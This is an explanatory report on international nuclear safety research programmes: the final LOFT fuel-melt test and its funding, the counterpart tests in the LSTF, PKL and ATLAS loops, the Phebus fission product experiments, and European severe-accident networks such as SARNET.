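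For LP-FP-2, the last test, the planners could accept severe damage as long as someone could clean it up. They surrounded the central bundle with a thick insulating shroud, so that it could overheat while the outer fuel stayed below its safety limit. They also lowered the starting power from 33 to 25 megawatts. This slowed the heating of the outer fuel but had less effect on the centre, which drew much of its heat from a chemical reaction between the cladding and steam:

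Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂ + heat

The fuel was a compromise. Its burn-up, the energy it had produced per unit mass, was 430 megawatt-days per tonne, compared with about 30,000 for typical power plant fuel. It therefore contained too few fission products, and in the wrong proportions. The project rejected a proposal to mix in non-radioactive substitutes because nobody knew whether they would behave like the real products, and the project could not repeat the test.

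The central bundle stayed above 2,100 kelvin (1,827°C) for more than four and a half minutes, against a target of three. The twelve control rods burst and filled the steam with fine particles, mostly silver. Melted material blocked parts of the bundle at two levels but left a path for water. Operators ended the test by flooding the core, but the fuel then became even hotter. The emergency water boiled and supplied steam to a heat-producing reaction that had been short of it until then.

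About 80 per cent of the hydrogen formed during this reflooding. Between 2 and 5 per cent of the bundle's fission products escaped before the reflooding and another 14 per cent during it, so roughly three quarters or more of the release came after cooling had begun. The fuel's structure and the late failure of several thermocouples also suggest a second temperature peak. Emergency water eventually cooled the core, but operators who flood a badly overheated core should first expect a burst of hydrogen and radioactivity, and the plant must be able to contain both.

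Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* describes the melting of the bundle as "somewhat fulfilling" the reactor's original purpose. The melting took place 23 years after the first plan and involved a single bundle instead of a whole core.

### What members did when the money ran short

In December 1983, after four of the eight tests, the board's expert advisers reviewed the costs. New instruments and fuel examinations had pushed the estimate towards $100 million. The extra countries that members had hoped for had not joined, and $3 million of the promised funding was still uncertain, mainly because talks with industry in Germany and Japan were slow.

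The advisers cut most of the planned fuel examination and some instruments, but the programme was still over budget. EG&G then offered five options. The first four would have saved money by replacing or dropping one or both of the fission product tests, which too many members wanted to keep. "Option 5" kept every test but removed EG&G's analysis of the results from the budget. Members would do the analysis themselves, with EG&G's help. The board accepted this option in February 1984, and the budget stayed at about $91.2 million.

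Fell and Modro count the closer collaboration that followed among the project's major achievements. Engineers in several countries ran similar codes on the same test and compared their mistakes, so they learned more than they would have from a finished report. *Swiss contributions in the framework of the OECD LOFT research program* (Guentay, 1991) illustrates what a small member could gain. Guentay worked in Idaho from 1983 to 1985 and helped to plan experiments. Switzerland also chaired the advisory group for about three years, and a Swiss hot laboratory analysed samples from LP-FP-1.

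But Option 5 moved costs from the project to its members' national budgets, and the work was slow. Japan finished its comparison of the first two small-break tests in December 1987, more than four years after the tests. The British comparison for LP-LB-1 took five years.

The new arrangement also made a dispute over computer codes more urgent. The project agreement entitled each member to copies of the programs "used under this Agreement", which members understood to mean free copies of the NRC codes that EG&G used. The older version of RELAP5 turned out to predict small breaks poorly and large ones even worse, so members needed its replacement and the latest version of TRAC, an NRC code better suited to large breaks. But development had cost more than the NRC expected, and the agency would release the new versions only under separate agreements that required recipients to contribute work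 in return.

The board conceded that the clause covered only codes that were already freely available. In return, it asked that EG&G use its best codes and that separate agreements be available to every member who wanted one. In February 1984 the NRC promised to speed up these agreements, and by July all members had suitable arrangements. The wording had favoured the members, but the NRC owned the codes and could withhold them. Option 5 may have helped the members, because they could hardly do the project's analysis without the codes.

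The cuts to fuel examination left no money to dissect the fuel bundle after LP-FP-2, a test that had produced rare evidence of how a large bundle melts. The cost of the extra work was $3.85 million according to the full account and $3.5 million according to the executive summary. France offered data from two tests in its Phebus reactor, the use of a French laboratory for the dissection, and some cash. The board declined because the data fell outside the project's aims, shipping the fuel would have used up most of the saving, and it did not want to start accepting work in place of money.

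The existing members paid instead, and the United States contributed a third of the cost and took over the clean-up. EG&G filled the bundle with resin, sawed out 20 slices and examined them under microscopes. The slices provided part of the evidence that the fuel had been hottest during reflooding. The extension cost about 4 per cent of the original budget, and leaving this work out of the first plan was a false economy.

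### How reliable is the members' account?

The people who wrote the project's history had an interest in its success. Fell worked for the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a member of the project, and Modro had moved from an Austrian research centre to EG&G, which ran the tests. The executive summary openly presents the project as an encouragement to others and is in places more positive than the full account. For example, it says the large-break tests improved understanding of the thermocouples, while the full account explains that experts still disagreed about them.

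The failures are nevertheless easy to find in both documents, including the gas bubble, the false valve signal and the wrong predictions for LP-SB-2. Members had little reason to invent results that showed their own codes to be wrong, so these findings are more credible than general statements about successful collaboration. The NEA's data package for LP-FP-2 also lists LOFT's weaknesses, including the short core, coolant that bypassed the core and inadequate measurements in some areas.

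Sources still differ on the peak temperature and date of the LP-FP-2 test. *Postirradiation examination results from the LP-FP-2 center fuel module* puts the hottest spots above 3,120 kelvin, the melting point of the fuel, while the project's summary says that they probably exceeded 2,800. The temperatures are hard to reconstruct because the test destroyed some of its own instruments. The same paper dates the test to 9 July 1985, while the NEA's data package dates it to 7 March, probably a misreading of the American date 7/3.

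Later publications are good evidence that the measurements were usable. In Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989), in *Review of LOFT [Loss-of-Fluid Test] Large Break experiments [OECD LOFT Project]*, experts from five organisations describe the large-break tests as having had a major impact on understanding of these accidents. A 1991 article in *Nuclear Technology* compared hydrogen production in LP-FP-2 with other experiments, and a 1994 report used the test to check an American code for damaged cores. These publications are weaker evidence that the project was worth $91 million, because the 1989 reviewers all worked in member countries and the 1994 report came from EG&G.

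The high cost is easiest to justify for LP-FP-2, because no electrically heated loop could have released real fission products. The six cooling tests are harder to justify. They exposed errors in important codes, but a cheaper facility might have found some of those errors, and in 1980 the NRC's advisers had already doubted the value of running many more such tests.

In 1982 the project's members had argued for keeping LOFT and its crew available in case an unexpected accident needed study. This was one of the aims that had brought them together. The NEA's *Loss-of-fluid Test (LOFT) Project* calls the facility irreplaceable and acknowledges that the project found no way to keep it.

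## How do test loops in Japan, Germany and Korea answer the same safety question?

Since LOFT closed, NEA members have studied whole cooling systems mainly in loops with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Most of the joint tests took place in three of these loops: the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) in Japan, PKL in Germany and ATLAS in Korea. With heaters, staff can cut the power when the rods get too hot, and they can repeat a simulated accident with one condition changed.

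All three represent pressurised water reactors, but each host based its loop on a design used at home.

| | LSTF | PKL | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Japan Atomic Energy Agency | Framatome, in Erlangen | Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute |
| Plant it represents | Westinghouse type, 1,100 MW of electricity | Siemens type, 1,300 MW of electricity | APR1400, 4,000 MW of heat |
| Height | Full | Full | Half |
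| Volume | 1/48 | 1/145 | 1/288 |
| Highest pressure | As in the plant | 50 bar | As in the plant |
| Loops | Two, each standing in for two | Four | Two hot legs and four cold legs |

These plants run at about 155 bar, so PKL can only simulate what happens in an accident after the pressure first drops. The loops don't need full power, because the accidents begin with a shutdown and the heaters only have to reproduce decay heat. According to Carlos, Querol and colleagues (2016), in *Post-test analysis of the ROSA/LSTF and PKL counterpart tests*, LSTF's 1,008 rods can produce 14 per cent of the plant's power, scaled to the size of the loop, and PKL's 314 rods can produce 10 per cent.

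### How to shrink a reactor

Baek and colleagues (2005), in *KAERI Integral Effect Test Program and the ATLAS Design*, describe ATLAS as having half the height and 1/288 of the volume of an APR1400. Its flow area must therefore be 1/144 of the plant's, which makes the pipes about a twelfth as wide. With h for the height ratio and a for the area ratio,

volume = a × h = 1/144 × 1/2 = 1/288

Gravity drives the water when the pumps stop, and the speed it can reach depends on the square root of the height. Time is distance divided by speed, so it changes by the same factor:

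velocity = √h ≈ 0.71

time = h / √h = √h ≈ 0.71

An event that takes 1,000 seconds in the plant should take about 707 seconds in ATLAS. The heaters also have to give each kilogram of water as much heat as the real core would. Since the flow through the core depends on area times velocity,

power = a × √h = 1/144 × 0.71 ≈ 1/204

At this power ratio of 1/204, an APR1400's full power of 4,000 megawatts corresponds to about 19.6 megawatts. Multiplying the power ratio by the time ratio gives 1/288, the same as the volume ratio, so each litre of water receives as much heat over the whole accident as it would in the plant.

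In a full-height loop, h equals 1, so the accident runs at the same speed as in the plant, and power is reduced by the same factor as volume. PKL fits this rule, since its diameters are 1/12 of the plant's and its volume and power are both 1/145.

The decision to build ATLAS at half height caused a lot of debate, according to the trade publication NS Energy. A full-height loop of the same volume would have needed pipes only a seventeenth as wide as the plant's. Halving the height allows wider pipes, which lose less heat for the water they hold and give steam and water more room to separate. But it also causes distortions. If the number of rods shrinks with the flow area, each metre of rod has to produce 1.41 times as much heat as in the plant. Water also escapes from a high-pressure circuit at a speed that depends on the pressure, not the height, so a break with 1/144 of the real area would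 drain ATLAS too fast. The break should instead have about 1/204 of the real area.

No choice of scaling ratios reproduces every feature of a reactor. A pipe a twelfth as wide has twelve times as much wall for each litre of water, so it loses too much heat. PKL's operators make up for this with extra heating, but that heating can affect the test. In *Analysis of the Test OECD-PKL2 G7.1 with the Thermal-Hydraulic System Code TRACE*, Belaïd, Freixa and Zerkak (2013) suspect that it kept the pressure in the steam generators flatter than their code predicted.

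LSTF's designers merged four loops into two to make the horizontal pipes wide enough for steam and water to flow in realistic patterns. PKL's designers kept all four, so the facility can show what happens when only one loop behaves differently from the others.

A counterpart test helps analysts separate the physics of an accident from these distortions. If loops with different proportions give the same result, scale probably didn't cause it. If the results differ, analysts have a short list of differences between the loops to examine. Agreement is still weaker evidence than a full-size test, because the loops could share a fault.

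### The same break in Japan and Germany

A worrying result at LSTF led to one such comparison. When a core overheats, operators cannot measure the cladding temperature directly. In many countries they rely on thermocouples above the core, which measure the temperature of the steam leaving it, and they follow instructions to act once this core exit temperature reaches a set value. Suzuki, Takeda and Nakamura (2009) describe the first test of the ROSA project, which simulated a break at the top of the reactor vessel. The core began to dry out well before the thermocouples showed it, and the test operators had to end the test early to protect the rods.

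An NEA working group then compared data from several facilities and found a marked difference between cladding and core exit temperatures in all of them. It suggested a closer study, and the ROSA-2 and PKL-2 projects simulated the same accident in their test loops. The PKL team carried out its test, G7.1, in July 2011.

The scenario was a small break in a hot leg combined with two failures: the high-pressure injection pumps did not start, and the steam generators did not cool down automatically. At first the steam generators kept the core safe because steam from the core condensed in their tubes and ran back as water. This held the primary circuit at about 45 bar, which was too high for the accumulators, which inject at about 26 bar, and for the low-pressure pumps, which need less than 8 bar. Water kept escaping through the break until the top of the core was dry.

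When the core exit temperature reached 350°C, the operators fully opened the relief valves on the steam generators. As in LOFT's Italian test, this lowered the primary pressure until the accumulators and then the pumps could inject.

PKL could not start from full pressure, so the Japanese team brought LSTF down to PKL's conditions. The team first let the accident run from normal operating pressure. The core dried out at about 80 bar, and the team injected water when the hottest rod reached 750 kelvin (477°C). It then closed the break, lowered the pressure to about 45 bar and opened the break again. Times in the table start from this second opening.

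| Seconds after the break opened | LSTF | PKL |
|---|---|---|
| Rods start to heat up | 660 | 937 |
| Core exit reaches 350°C | 1,067 | 1,302 |
| Operators open the relief valves | 1,071 | 1,317 |
| Hottest rod reaches its peak | 1,090 | 1,389 |
| Accumulators start to inject | 1,177 | 1,483 |
| Low-pressure pumps start to inject | 1,680 | 1,866 |

The LSTF figures and the first PKL figure come from Carlos and colleagues. The other PKL figures come from Belaïd and colleagues, because the later paper, by Carlos and colleagues, shows the PKL valves opening before the temperature that triggers them is reached. The later paper also gives three different times for the second opening of the LSTF break, so the LSTF figures could be up to 161 seconds too high, though the order of events would stay the same.

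Both cores recovered, and in each the hottest rod began to cool about a minute and a half before the accumulators injected any water. The falling pressure probably cooled the rods by making the remaining water boil more violently, so that froth rose and wetted the hot part. Since this happened in two loops of different size, operators can be fairly confident that opening the valves helps straight away.

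The main difference was that LSTF's rods heated up earlier and faster. Carlos and colleagues used the TRACE code to look for the cause. In PKL, water can flow between the top of the vessel and the space just above the core, while in LSTF a barrier separates the two. When they closed this path in their PKL model, the heat-up came earlier by about the time difference between the two calculations. Giving the PKL core LSTF's uneven power distribution changed the peak temperatures but not the timing.

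The vessel's shape therefore seems to explain more of the timing than the loop's size does. But this result comes from a calculation rather than a second experiment, and the same model had been wrong about where the water was in the vessel. The direction of the break may also have affected the timing. Belaïd and colleagues describe PKL's break as facing upwards, while Carlos and colleagues place LSTF's on the underside of the pipe, where water would escape faster. If both descriptions are right, the two tests were less alike than planned.

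### Can operators trust the core exit temperature?

In this accident the signal came in time, 23 seconds before the hottest rod reached its peak temperature at LSTF and 87 seconds before at PKL. But the core exit temperature reading lagged behind the cladding temperature. At PKL, it kept rising for 68 seconds after the cladding had started to cool. Belaïd and colleagues state that the reading always responds late and is always lower than the highest cladding temperature. One reason is that steam from the hottest rods mixes with cooler steam on its way up.

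The size of the gap depends on the pressure, the break, the shape of the vessel and the position of the thermocouples. Each plant therefore needs a trigger temperature chosen for its design, and some breaks need another signal altogether. The ROSA test with a break at the top of the vessel showed this most clearly, and a later review of four LOFT experiments supported it.

Computer codes are an unreliable way to choose the trigger. In the PKL calculation by Carlos and colleagues, the calculated cladding temperature for a given core exit temperature was always lower than the measured one. In the LSTF calculation, it was also too low at high temperatures, which matter most. An engineer who set the trigger from these calculations alone would overestimate the safety margin.

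Belaïd and colleagues also used TRACE for the PKL test, though in an earlier version, and their errors were almost opposite to those of Carlos and colleagues. Their calculated times were 178 seconds too late for the accumulators finishing and 164 seconds too late for the low-pressure pumps, while those of Carlos and colleagues were 148 and 124 seconds too early. Belaïd and colleagues calculated a peak cladding temperature 83 degrees too low, and Carlos and colleagues calculated one slightly too high. One team had represented the vessel as a set of simple pipes and the other in three dimensions. This user effect also appeared in the RBHT project.

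Both teams could see the measurements while they worked. Blind exercises are closer to licensing work, because licensing analysts have no measurements of the accident they calculate. Some of the RBHT teams' blind predictions were too high and others were too low.

The NEA has organised such comparisons, called international standard problems, since 1974. It had completed 50 by 2012, some blind and some open, and four of them used tests from LOFT. The PKL and ROSA members also held their own workshops. One in October 2012 had 45 presentations, including analyses of the counterpart test.

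### Questions that suit only one loop

Some questions depend on a feature that only one of the test loops has. PKL's four separate coolant loops, for example, helped settle a concern about boron. Operators dissolve boron in the coolant because it absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. When the coolant boils after a small break, the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses in the steam generators as nearly pure water. If a large amount of this water reached the core at once, the chain reaction might restart.

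The PKL team measured boron concentrations while the natural flow of water resumed. The pure water could fill no more than a low section of pipe before each pump and part of the pipe leading to it. The flow also restarted at different times in different loops. Even under unfavourable conditions, the water entering the vessel contained at least 700 parts per million of boron. The NEA concluded in 2012 that experiments had settled the issue for small breaks. Whether 700 parts per million is enough still depends on the fuel in a particular core. A later PKL project studied boron again for a different accident, a loss of cooling during shutdown.

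ATLAS, like the Korean APR1400, injects emergency water directly into the vessel, through the ring-shaped gap around the core, while LSTF and PKL feed their accumulator water through the pipes. In an ATLAS test of reflooding after a large break, Hyun-Sik Park of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute found that between 20 and 60 per cent of the emergency water bypassed the core in the later part of the test. Steam also held back the water rising into the core, as it had in the American Semiscale tests. The exact percentages may not apply to a real plant, because the gap in ATLAS is much narrower, but the owners of a code can check it against the test before they use it for an APR1400.

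### One group of members, several hosts

Each test loop's host offers its own projects, which last three or four years, and organisations decide whether to join each one. The NEA has never had a single long-term programme for these loops. The dates and most of the budget figures come from the NEA's *Primary Coolant Loop Test Facility (PKL) Project* and the agency's other project lists.

| Project | Host | Dates | Members | Budget (million) |
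|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKL-1 | Germany | 2004–2007 | – | $3.6 |
| ROSA | Japan | 2005–2009 | 14 countries | – |
| PKL-2 | Germany | 2008–2011 | 14 countries | €3.9 |
| ROSA-2 | Japan | 2009–2012 | 14 countries | €2.7 |
| PKL-3 | Germany | 2012–2016 | – | €4.58 |
| ATLAS | Korea | 2014–2017 | – | – |
| PKL-4 | Germany | 2016–2020 | 13 countries | €4.78 |
| ATLAS-2 | Korea | 2017–2020 | – | – |
| ETHARINUS (PKL and other loops) | Germany | 2020–2024 | 24 organisations, 14 countries | €4.9 |
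| ATLAS-3 | Korea | 2021–2024 | 19 organisations, 10 countries (planned) | €4.0 |
| ATLAS-4 | Korea | 2025– | 20 organisations | – |

These projects are cheap compared with LOFT. PKL-4 completed eight experiments for €4.78 million, or about €0.6 million each. The hosts had already built the loops for national programmes, and the budgets do not cover upkeep between projects. Until 2024, PKL's longest gap between projects was the eleven months between the first and the second.

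Much the same group of countries took part in each host's projects. NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) lists 13 countries that belonged to ROSA-2 and PKL-2 at the same time, including all three hosts. This overlap made the counterpart test easier to arrange, since most members would receive both sets of data. Korea had taken part in both projects before it offered its own loop in 2014. Because the projects were separate, countries could also choose which ones to join. The plan for ATLAS-3 included the regulator of the United Arab Emirates, which oversees four APR1400 reactors and so has an interest in a test loop that models one.

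Under this arrangement, analysts can easily apply their skills to tests run in other countries. Belaïd and colleagues worked in Switzerland, with Swiss and Spanish public funding, on a German test that had a Japanese counterpart. They used an American code and a model of PKL that began at a Spanish university. Operators' skills are harder to transfer because they depend on the particular valves, heaters and instruments of each loop.

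Having several hosts also limits the damage when one drops out. ETHARINUS was to include tests in PSB-VVER, a Russian loop that members lost access to after Russia's suspension, but the project still ran until September 2024. Old measurements also remain useful. *ROSA/LSTF Test and RELAP5 Analyses on PWR Cold Leg Small-Break LOCA* (Takeda and Ohtsu, 2017) describes a PKL-3 experiment that repeated an earlier LSTF test, this time with a break in a cold leg. PKL-4 added a counterpart test with a medium-sized break.

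The loops can only partly replace each other. LSTF is the only one that combines full height with full pressure, and it has three times the volume of PKL. The first ROSA project came about partly because LSTF was in danger of closing.

### Where the three loops stand in 2026

ATLAS is the only one of the three with a current joint project. The project's fourth phase began with a meeting near Paris in April 2025 (NEA's *ATLAS Phase 4 project launches to tackle challenging thermal-hydraulic safety issues*). The members held their third meeting in Brussels in April 2026, and their programme now covers small modular reactors as well as larger plants (NEA's *ATLAS4 meetings Bel V (3)*).

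PKL has had no joint project of its own since ETHARINUS ended. The NEA's *Experimental Thermal Hydraulics for Analysis, Research and Innovations in NUclear Safety (ETHARINUS)* describes a proposed successor on passive safety systems, which cool a reactor without pumps. Framatome would run it with LUT University in Finland and France's CEA. LUT and CEA propose 11 tests in total. Framatome would give members access to data from 15 PKL experiments it has already carried out, but the proposal includes no new experiments at PKL.

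LSTF has not hosted an NEA project since ROSA-2 ended in 2012, though it has not necessarily closed. Analysts still use its results. For example, a 2024 paper relied on a test from 1988. Under their current agreement, members who wanted a new experiment at full pressure today could use only the half-height loop in Korea.

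## What did the Phebus experiments show, and how was severe accident research then shared out?

Researchers used Phebus, a CEA research reactor at Cadarache in southern France, to study what escapes from nuclear fuel when it melts. The electrically heated loops in Japan, Germany and Korea cannot show this. In five tests between 1993 and 2004, the researchers melted small amounts of fuel, and in most tests they followed the fission products through a model cooling circuit into a model containment. They wanted better estimates of the source term, the amount and chemical form of the radioactive material that a damaged plant releases.

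### Who paid for the tests

The Phebus FP (fission products) programme, including the analysis, ran from 1988 to 2010. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, about 80 people worked on it each year. IPSN, the French safety institute that later became IRSN, launched it with the Commission and EDF. It was not an NEA joint project. Fabre, Gouhier and colleagues list partners from the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, including the NRC and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute.

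According to a German government reply to questions from Green members of parliament, *Experimentelle Kernschmelzen in Phébus/Südfrankreich* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1993), CEA paid 30 per cent of the cost, EDF 25 per cent and the Commission 30 per cent. Organisations in Japan, Canada, South Korea and the United States paid the other 15 per cent. The Green members put the total at DM 270 million, which the government neither confirmed nor corrected. If that figure was right, the Commission paid about DM 81 million and the organisations in the four overseas countries about DM 40 million. France's share of 55 per cent was well below the nearly four fifths that the United States paid at LOFT.

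Germany paid nothing directly, and its government told parliament that it therefore had no influence over the tests. Some German money presumably reached the programme through the Commission's budget, and German laboratories later helped to analyse the results.

The Green members were mainly concerned about safety and cited an environmental institute in Hanover, which had warned that instruments could fail and valves could leak. The government expected some thermocouples inside the test capsule to fail and conceded that nobody could rule out leaks, but it trusted the French licensing process. According to *The PHEBUS Facility and Related Studies* (Belpomo, Cabrillat and Dousson, 2005), staff later found contamination repeatedly inside the sealed experimental vessel when they dismantled the circuits. The resulting stricter rules for entering the vessel were a major reason why the programme's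 cost rose.

### A small meltdown, step by step

Phebus could produce 38 megawatts of heat. Its core surrounded a sealed test cell and stayed intact during the experiments. In four of the tests, the cell held a bundle of 20 rods, each about a metre long, including one control rod.

Operators raised the reactor's power over several hours until the test fuel melted. Steam carried the released material through a pipe at about 700°C and then through a single upside-down U-shaped tube, which represented a steam generator and cooled the gas to 150°C. The material ended up in a 10-cubic-metre tank that represented the containment and had painted surfaces and a pool of water called the sump. The operators then shut down the reactor and spent several days measuring how the particles settled and what happened to the iodine.

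The model was about 1/5,000 the size of a French 900-megawatt plant, so the tank represented a containment of roughly 50,000 cubic metres. Cleaning the circuits and replacing parts between tests took about two years. Analysing each test took about five years, according to IRSN's *Programme accident grave PHEBUS PF* (2013).

*The Phebus Fission Product and Source Term International Programmes* (Clément and Zeyen, 2005) is the source of the dates and test conditions in the table. FPT-4 took place before FPT-3.

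| Test | Date | Fuel burn-up (MWd per tonne) | Control rod | Steam | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPT-0 | 2 December 1993 | Almost none (nine days in a reactor) | Silver-indium-cadmium | Plentiful | Cladding oxidised more violently than predicted, and some iodine arrived as gas |
| FPT-1 | 26 July 1996 | 23,000 | Silver-indium-cadmium | Plentiful | Iodine gas appeared early again, but in a smaller proportion |
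| FPT-2 | 12 October 2000 | 32,000 | Silver-indium-cadmium | Scarce | Revised codes reproduced the hydrogen production |
| FPT-3 | 18 November 2004 | 24,000 | Boron carbide | Scarce | About a tenth of the bundle collapsed, and far more of the iodine arrived as gas |
| FPT-4 | 22 July 1999 | 38,000 | None (bed of fuel fragments) | – | The fragments melted into a pool, probably after swelling had closed the gaps between them |

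All the tests except FPT-0 used fuel with at least 50 times the burn-up of the fuel in LOFT's LP-FP-2 test, so the amounts of fission products were much more realistic.

### Fuel that collapsed too early

Pure uranium oxide melts at about 3,100 kelvin (2,827°C). In Phebus, the fuel lost its shape and formed a molten pool at about 2,600 kelvin (2,327°C), plus or minus 200 degrees, probably because it reacted with molten cladding and other metals around it. Swelling and cracking may also have contributed. Codes can reproduce the final state of the bundles only if users lower the temperature at which the fuel collapses. An analyst who relied on the melting point of the pure oxide would overestimate how long a core keeps its shape.

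The cladding also behaved unexpectedly. As zirconium reacts with steam, a solid oxide shell forms around each rod and holds the molten metal beneath it. Once the shell breaks, the metal runs down and the reaction largely stops. In FPT-0 the reaction ran faster and hotter than the codes had predicted and produced hydrogen at a higher rate. Analysts repeated the calculation with the actual test conditions, and the results still didn't match the experiment, so the fault lay in the models. They then revised the temperature and thickness at which the codes assume the shell breaks. With this change, the codes correctly predicted hydrogen production in FPT-0, FPT-1 and FPT-2.

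Barium was another surprise. Much less of it escaped from the Phebus bundles than from small heated fuel samples, probably because it reacted with the cladding and perhaps with iron, both of which were missing from the small tests.

### Why was some of the iodine a gas?

Iodine contributes most to the short-term radiation risk from a severe accident. Before Phebus, specialists generally accepted that more than 95 per cent of the iodine would leave the fuel as caesium iodide. This compound condenses into particles, which settle and dissolve in the sump. Iodine gas stays in the air much longer and can escape through a leak.

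In FPT-0 and FPT-1, a small part of the iodine was already a gas early in the test. Over the following days, the gaseous share settled at about 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of all the iodine in the bundle. By 1995 the programme's managers were already describing FPT-0's results on fuel and iodine as "quite unexpected" (in *The severe accident research programme PHEBUS F.P*).

Clément and Zeyen think the gas most likely formed in the circuit, before it reached the tank, because the steam cooled too quickly at the bundle's exit and in the steam generator for the chemical reactions to finish. FPT-0 fits this explanation. Its almost fresh fuel released less material, which made the reactions slower, and a larger share of its iodine stayed gaseous. If they are right, the amount of gas depends on how sharply the temperature drops, which may be different in a real plant.

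Much of the caesium condensed in the hot pipe, and calculations suggest that most of it had combined with molybdenum. Analysts had often assumed that the caesium not bound to iodine would travel as caesium hydroxide instead.

The control rods also affected the iodine. Silver from the melted rod reached the sump and bound iodine into insoluble compounds, which kept the iodine from returning to the air. A plant's iodine release therefore depends partly on what its control rods contain. But silver could not remove the iodine already in the air, and some of that iodine reacted with the paint to form organic iodides. These were the main gaseous forms of iodine left at the end of the first two tests, and the filters on French plants hold back very little of them.

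Control rods in boiling water reactors, Russian-designed VVERs and the newest French reactors use boron carbide instead of silver-indium-cadmium. Boron carbide reacts with steam to produce boric acid and gases such as methane, which might help form organic iodides. Safety studies had not explicitly allowed for this. FPT-3, reported in December 2010, tested a boron carbide rod. A much larger share of the iodine reached the tank as gas than in the tests with silver-indium-cadmium rods.

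IRSN used the Phebus results to revise a French reference source term called S3, which describes a delayed release through the containment's filters. The estimate for organic iodine stayed about the same for 900-megawatt plants but was two to three times higher for 1,300- and 1,400-megawatt plants.

The codes did better on steam condensation and the settling of particles in the tank, which even simple models reproduced reasonably well. In the steam generator, however, the codes generally predicted about twice as much deposited material as the team measured, and nobody had a conclusive explanation in 2005.

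### The smaller tests that followed

Organisations from more than 20 countries modelled the FPT-1 test and compared their results in an international standard problem organised through the NEA's safety committee. Clément, Haste and colleagues, in *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT1 international standard problem (THENPHEBISP)*, describe the European network that supported the exercise from December 2001.

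The comparison could show where codes failed, but explaining the iodine results took new experiments. IRSN, CEA and EDF set up the International Source Term Programme, again with Commission support. It divided the problem between small rigs:

- CHIP reproduces the hot steam circuit without nuclear fuel and measures how much iodine is still a gas after sudden cooling.
- EPICUR exposes iodine, water and painted surfaces to radiation, as in a containment after an accident.
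- PARIS, which Framatome ran for IRSN, studied how iodine reacts with the substances that radiation creates in air.
- VERDON heats small samples of used fuel in a hot cell and measures what escapes.

Some of this work dealt with ruthenium, which had received less attention than iodine. If air reaches the fuel, 10 to 50 times more ruthenium may escape than in steam alone.

The NEA organised joint projects on the same questions. Canada hosted the Behaviour of Iodine Project, and IRSN hosted STEM at Cadarache. *Source term & Fission products*, a list of facilities from the later European severe accident project SEAKNOT, includes VERDON and EPICUR.

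IRSN also planned four more Phebus tests for 2007 to 2012, two on the source term and two on loss-of-coolant accidents, and experts met in Madrid in November 2003 to discuss them as an NEA project. Belpomo and colleagues report that the programme was postponed for lack of international money. They were CEA staff with an interest in keeping the reactor in use, but they also admit that there was no clear immediate need for more large severe accident experiments. The reactor never ran these tests, and the JRC now describes the facility as dismantled.

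### How did SARNET divide the work?

European laboratories were organising the next stage of severe accident research while the last Phebus test was in preparation. EURSAFE, a two-year project that began in December 2001, ranked the open questions and proposed a permanent network. The European Commission paid €400,000 and the partners €113,090, according to the project's final report on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects.

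The result was SARNET, the Severe Accident Research Network, which IRSN coordinated from 2004 to 2013. *Trends in severe accident research in Europe* (Van Dorsselaere et al., 2017) reports that the first phase had 52 partners from 21 countries, and the second had 47 from 24 countries, including some in North America and Asia. About 250 researchers and 30 doctoral students took part in the second phase, but their work added up to only 40 full-time posts, or about a seventh of each person's time on average.

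The Commission paid part of the cost, and the partners contributed their own staff and programmes. An earlier European scheme for severe accident research, which ran from 1990 to 1994, worked the same way. The Commission paid ECU 13 million of the ECU 62 million total, or 21 per cent, according to CORDIS's *Reinforced concerted action on reactor safety*. Van Dorsselaere and colleagues conclude from SARNET that research organisations need only a small incentive to cooperate. This is plausible for meetings and shared calculations, but large experiments need far more money.

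SARNET's partners continued the ranking. After two years of discussion, an expert group sorted 18 issues by how much they mattered for risk and how little was known about them. Six had high priority:

- how to cool a damaged core by flooding it
- how to cool molten core material that is eating into concrete
- what happens when the melt falls into water
- how hydrogen mixes and burns in the containment
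- how air affects the release of ruthenium
- how iodine behaves in the cooling circuit and the containment

Four issues had medium priority and five low priority. The group judged that the other three, including steam explosions in a weakened reactor vessel, could be closed. Research communities find it difficult to close an issue because a laboratory usually depends on the work. The group could only advise, but its ranking affected SARNET's own programme, which went from ten research areas in the first phase to five in the second. Partners revised the priorities again after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

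### ASTEC, the common code

The partners also worked on a common computer code, ASTEC, which IRSN developed with GRS. It simulates a severe accident from the first failure to the release of radioactivity. The project description on CORDIS calls ASTEC "the backbone of the integration". Partners were to turn what they learned into models for ASTEC and adapt the code to every type of water-cooled reactor in Europe. Through the code, a small research institute could use the results of experiments it had not paid for or taken part in.

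ASTEC is now part of routine safety work in France. By 2024, IRSN's risk studies used more than 400 ASTEC simulations of a core melting inside the reactor vessel and around 300 simulations of the later stages.

Everyone who uses a common code shares its errors, so it helps to have alternatives, as a later European project, IVMR, shows. It examined whether water around the outside of a reactor vessel can keep a molten core inside. For reactors of 900 to 1,300 megawatts, the calculated heat reaching the vessel wall ranged from about 0.5 to more than 3 megawatts per square metre, because the models layered the molten metal and oxide differently. In many cases the average was well above 1 megawatt per square metre, enough to threaten the vessel. If every partner had used the same description of the molten pool, they might not have noticed the uncertainty.

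### Giving outsiders access to a laboratory

SARNET owned no test facilities. Its partners could use some through separate European projects, such as LACOMECO, which opened four facilities at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for LACOMECO describes how the partners chose the experiments.

KIT invited proposals by the end of April 2010 and received seven. SARNET partners commented on them, and a selection panel met in Bratislava that July. The panel could select five tests, but it liked all three proposals for HYKA, a set of large vessels for hydrogen experiments, so KIT agreed to run six. The partners came from countries including Hungary, France, Poland and Slovenia. CEA had similarly opened its own facilities for molten core material from 2001, in a project called PLINIUS.

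A research institute in Budapest proposed one of the six tests, QUENCH-16. In the QUENCH facility at Karlsruhe, staff electrically heat a bundle of 21 rods until the cladding oxidises, then flood it with water. QUENCH-16 exposed the hot cladding to air before the flooding. Nitrogen from the air damaged the cladding, which greatly increased the risk that temperatures would run out of control during flooding. The Hungarian researchers learned this without having to build a facility, and the Karlsruhe staff gained an experiment they might not have chosen themselves.

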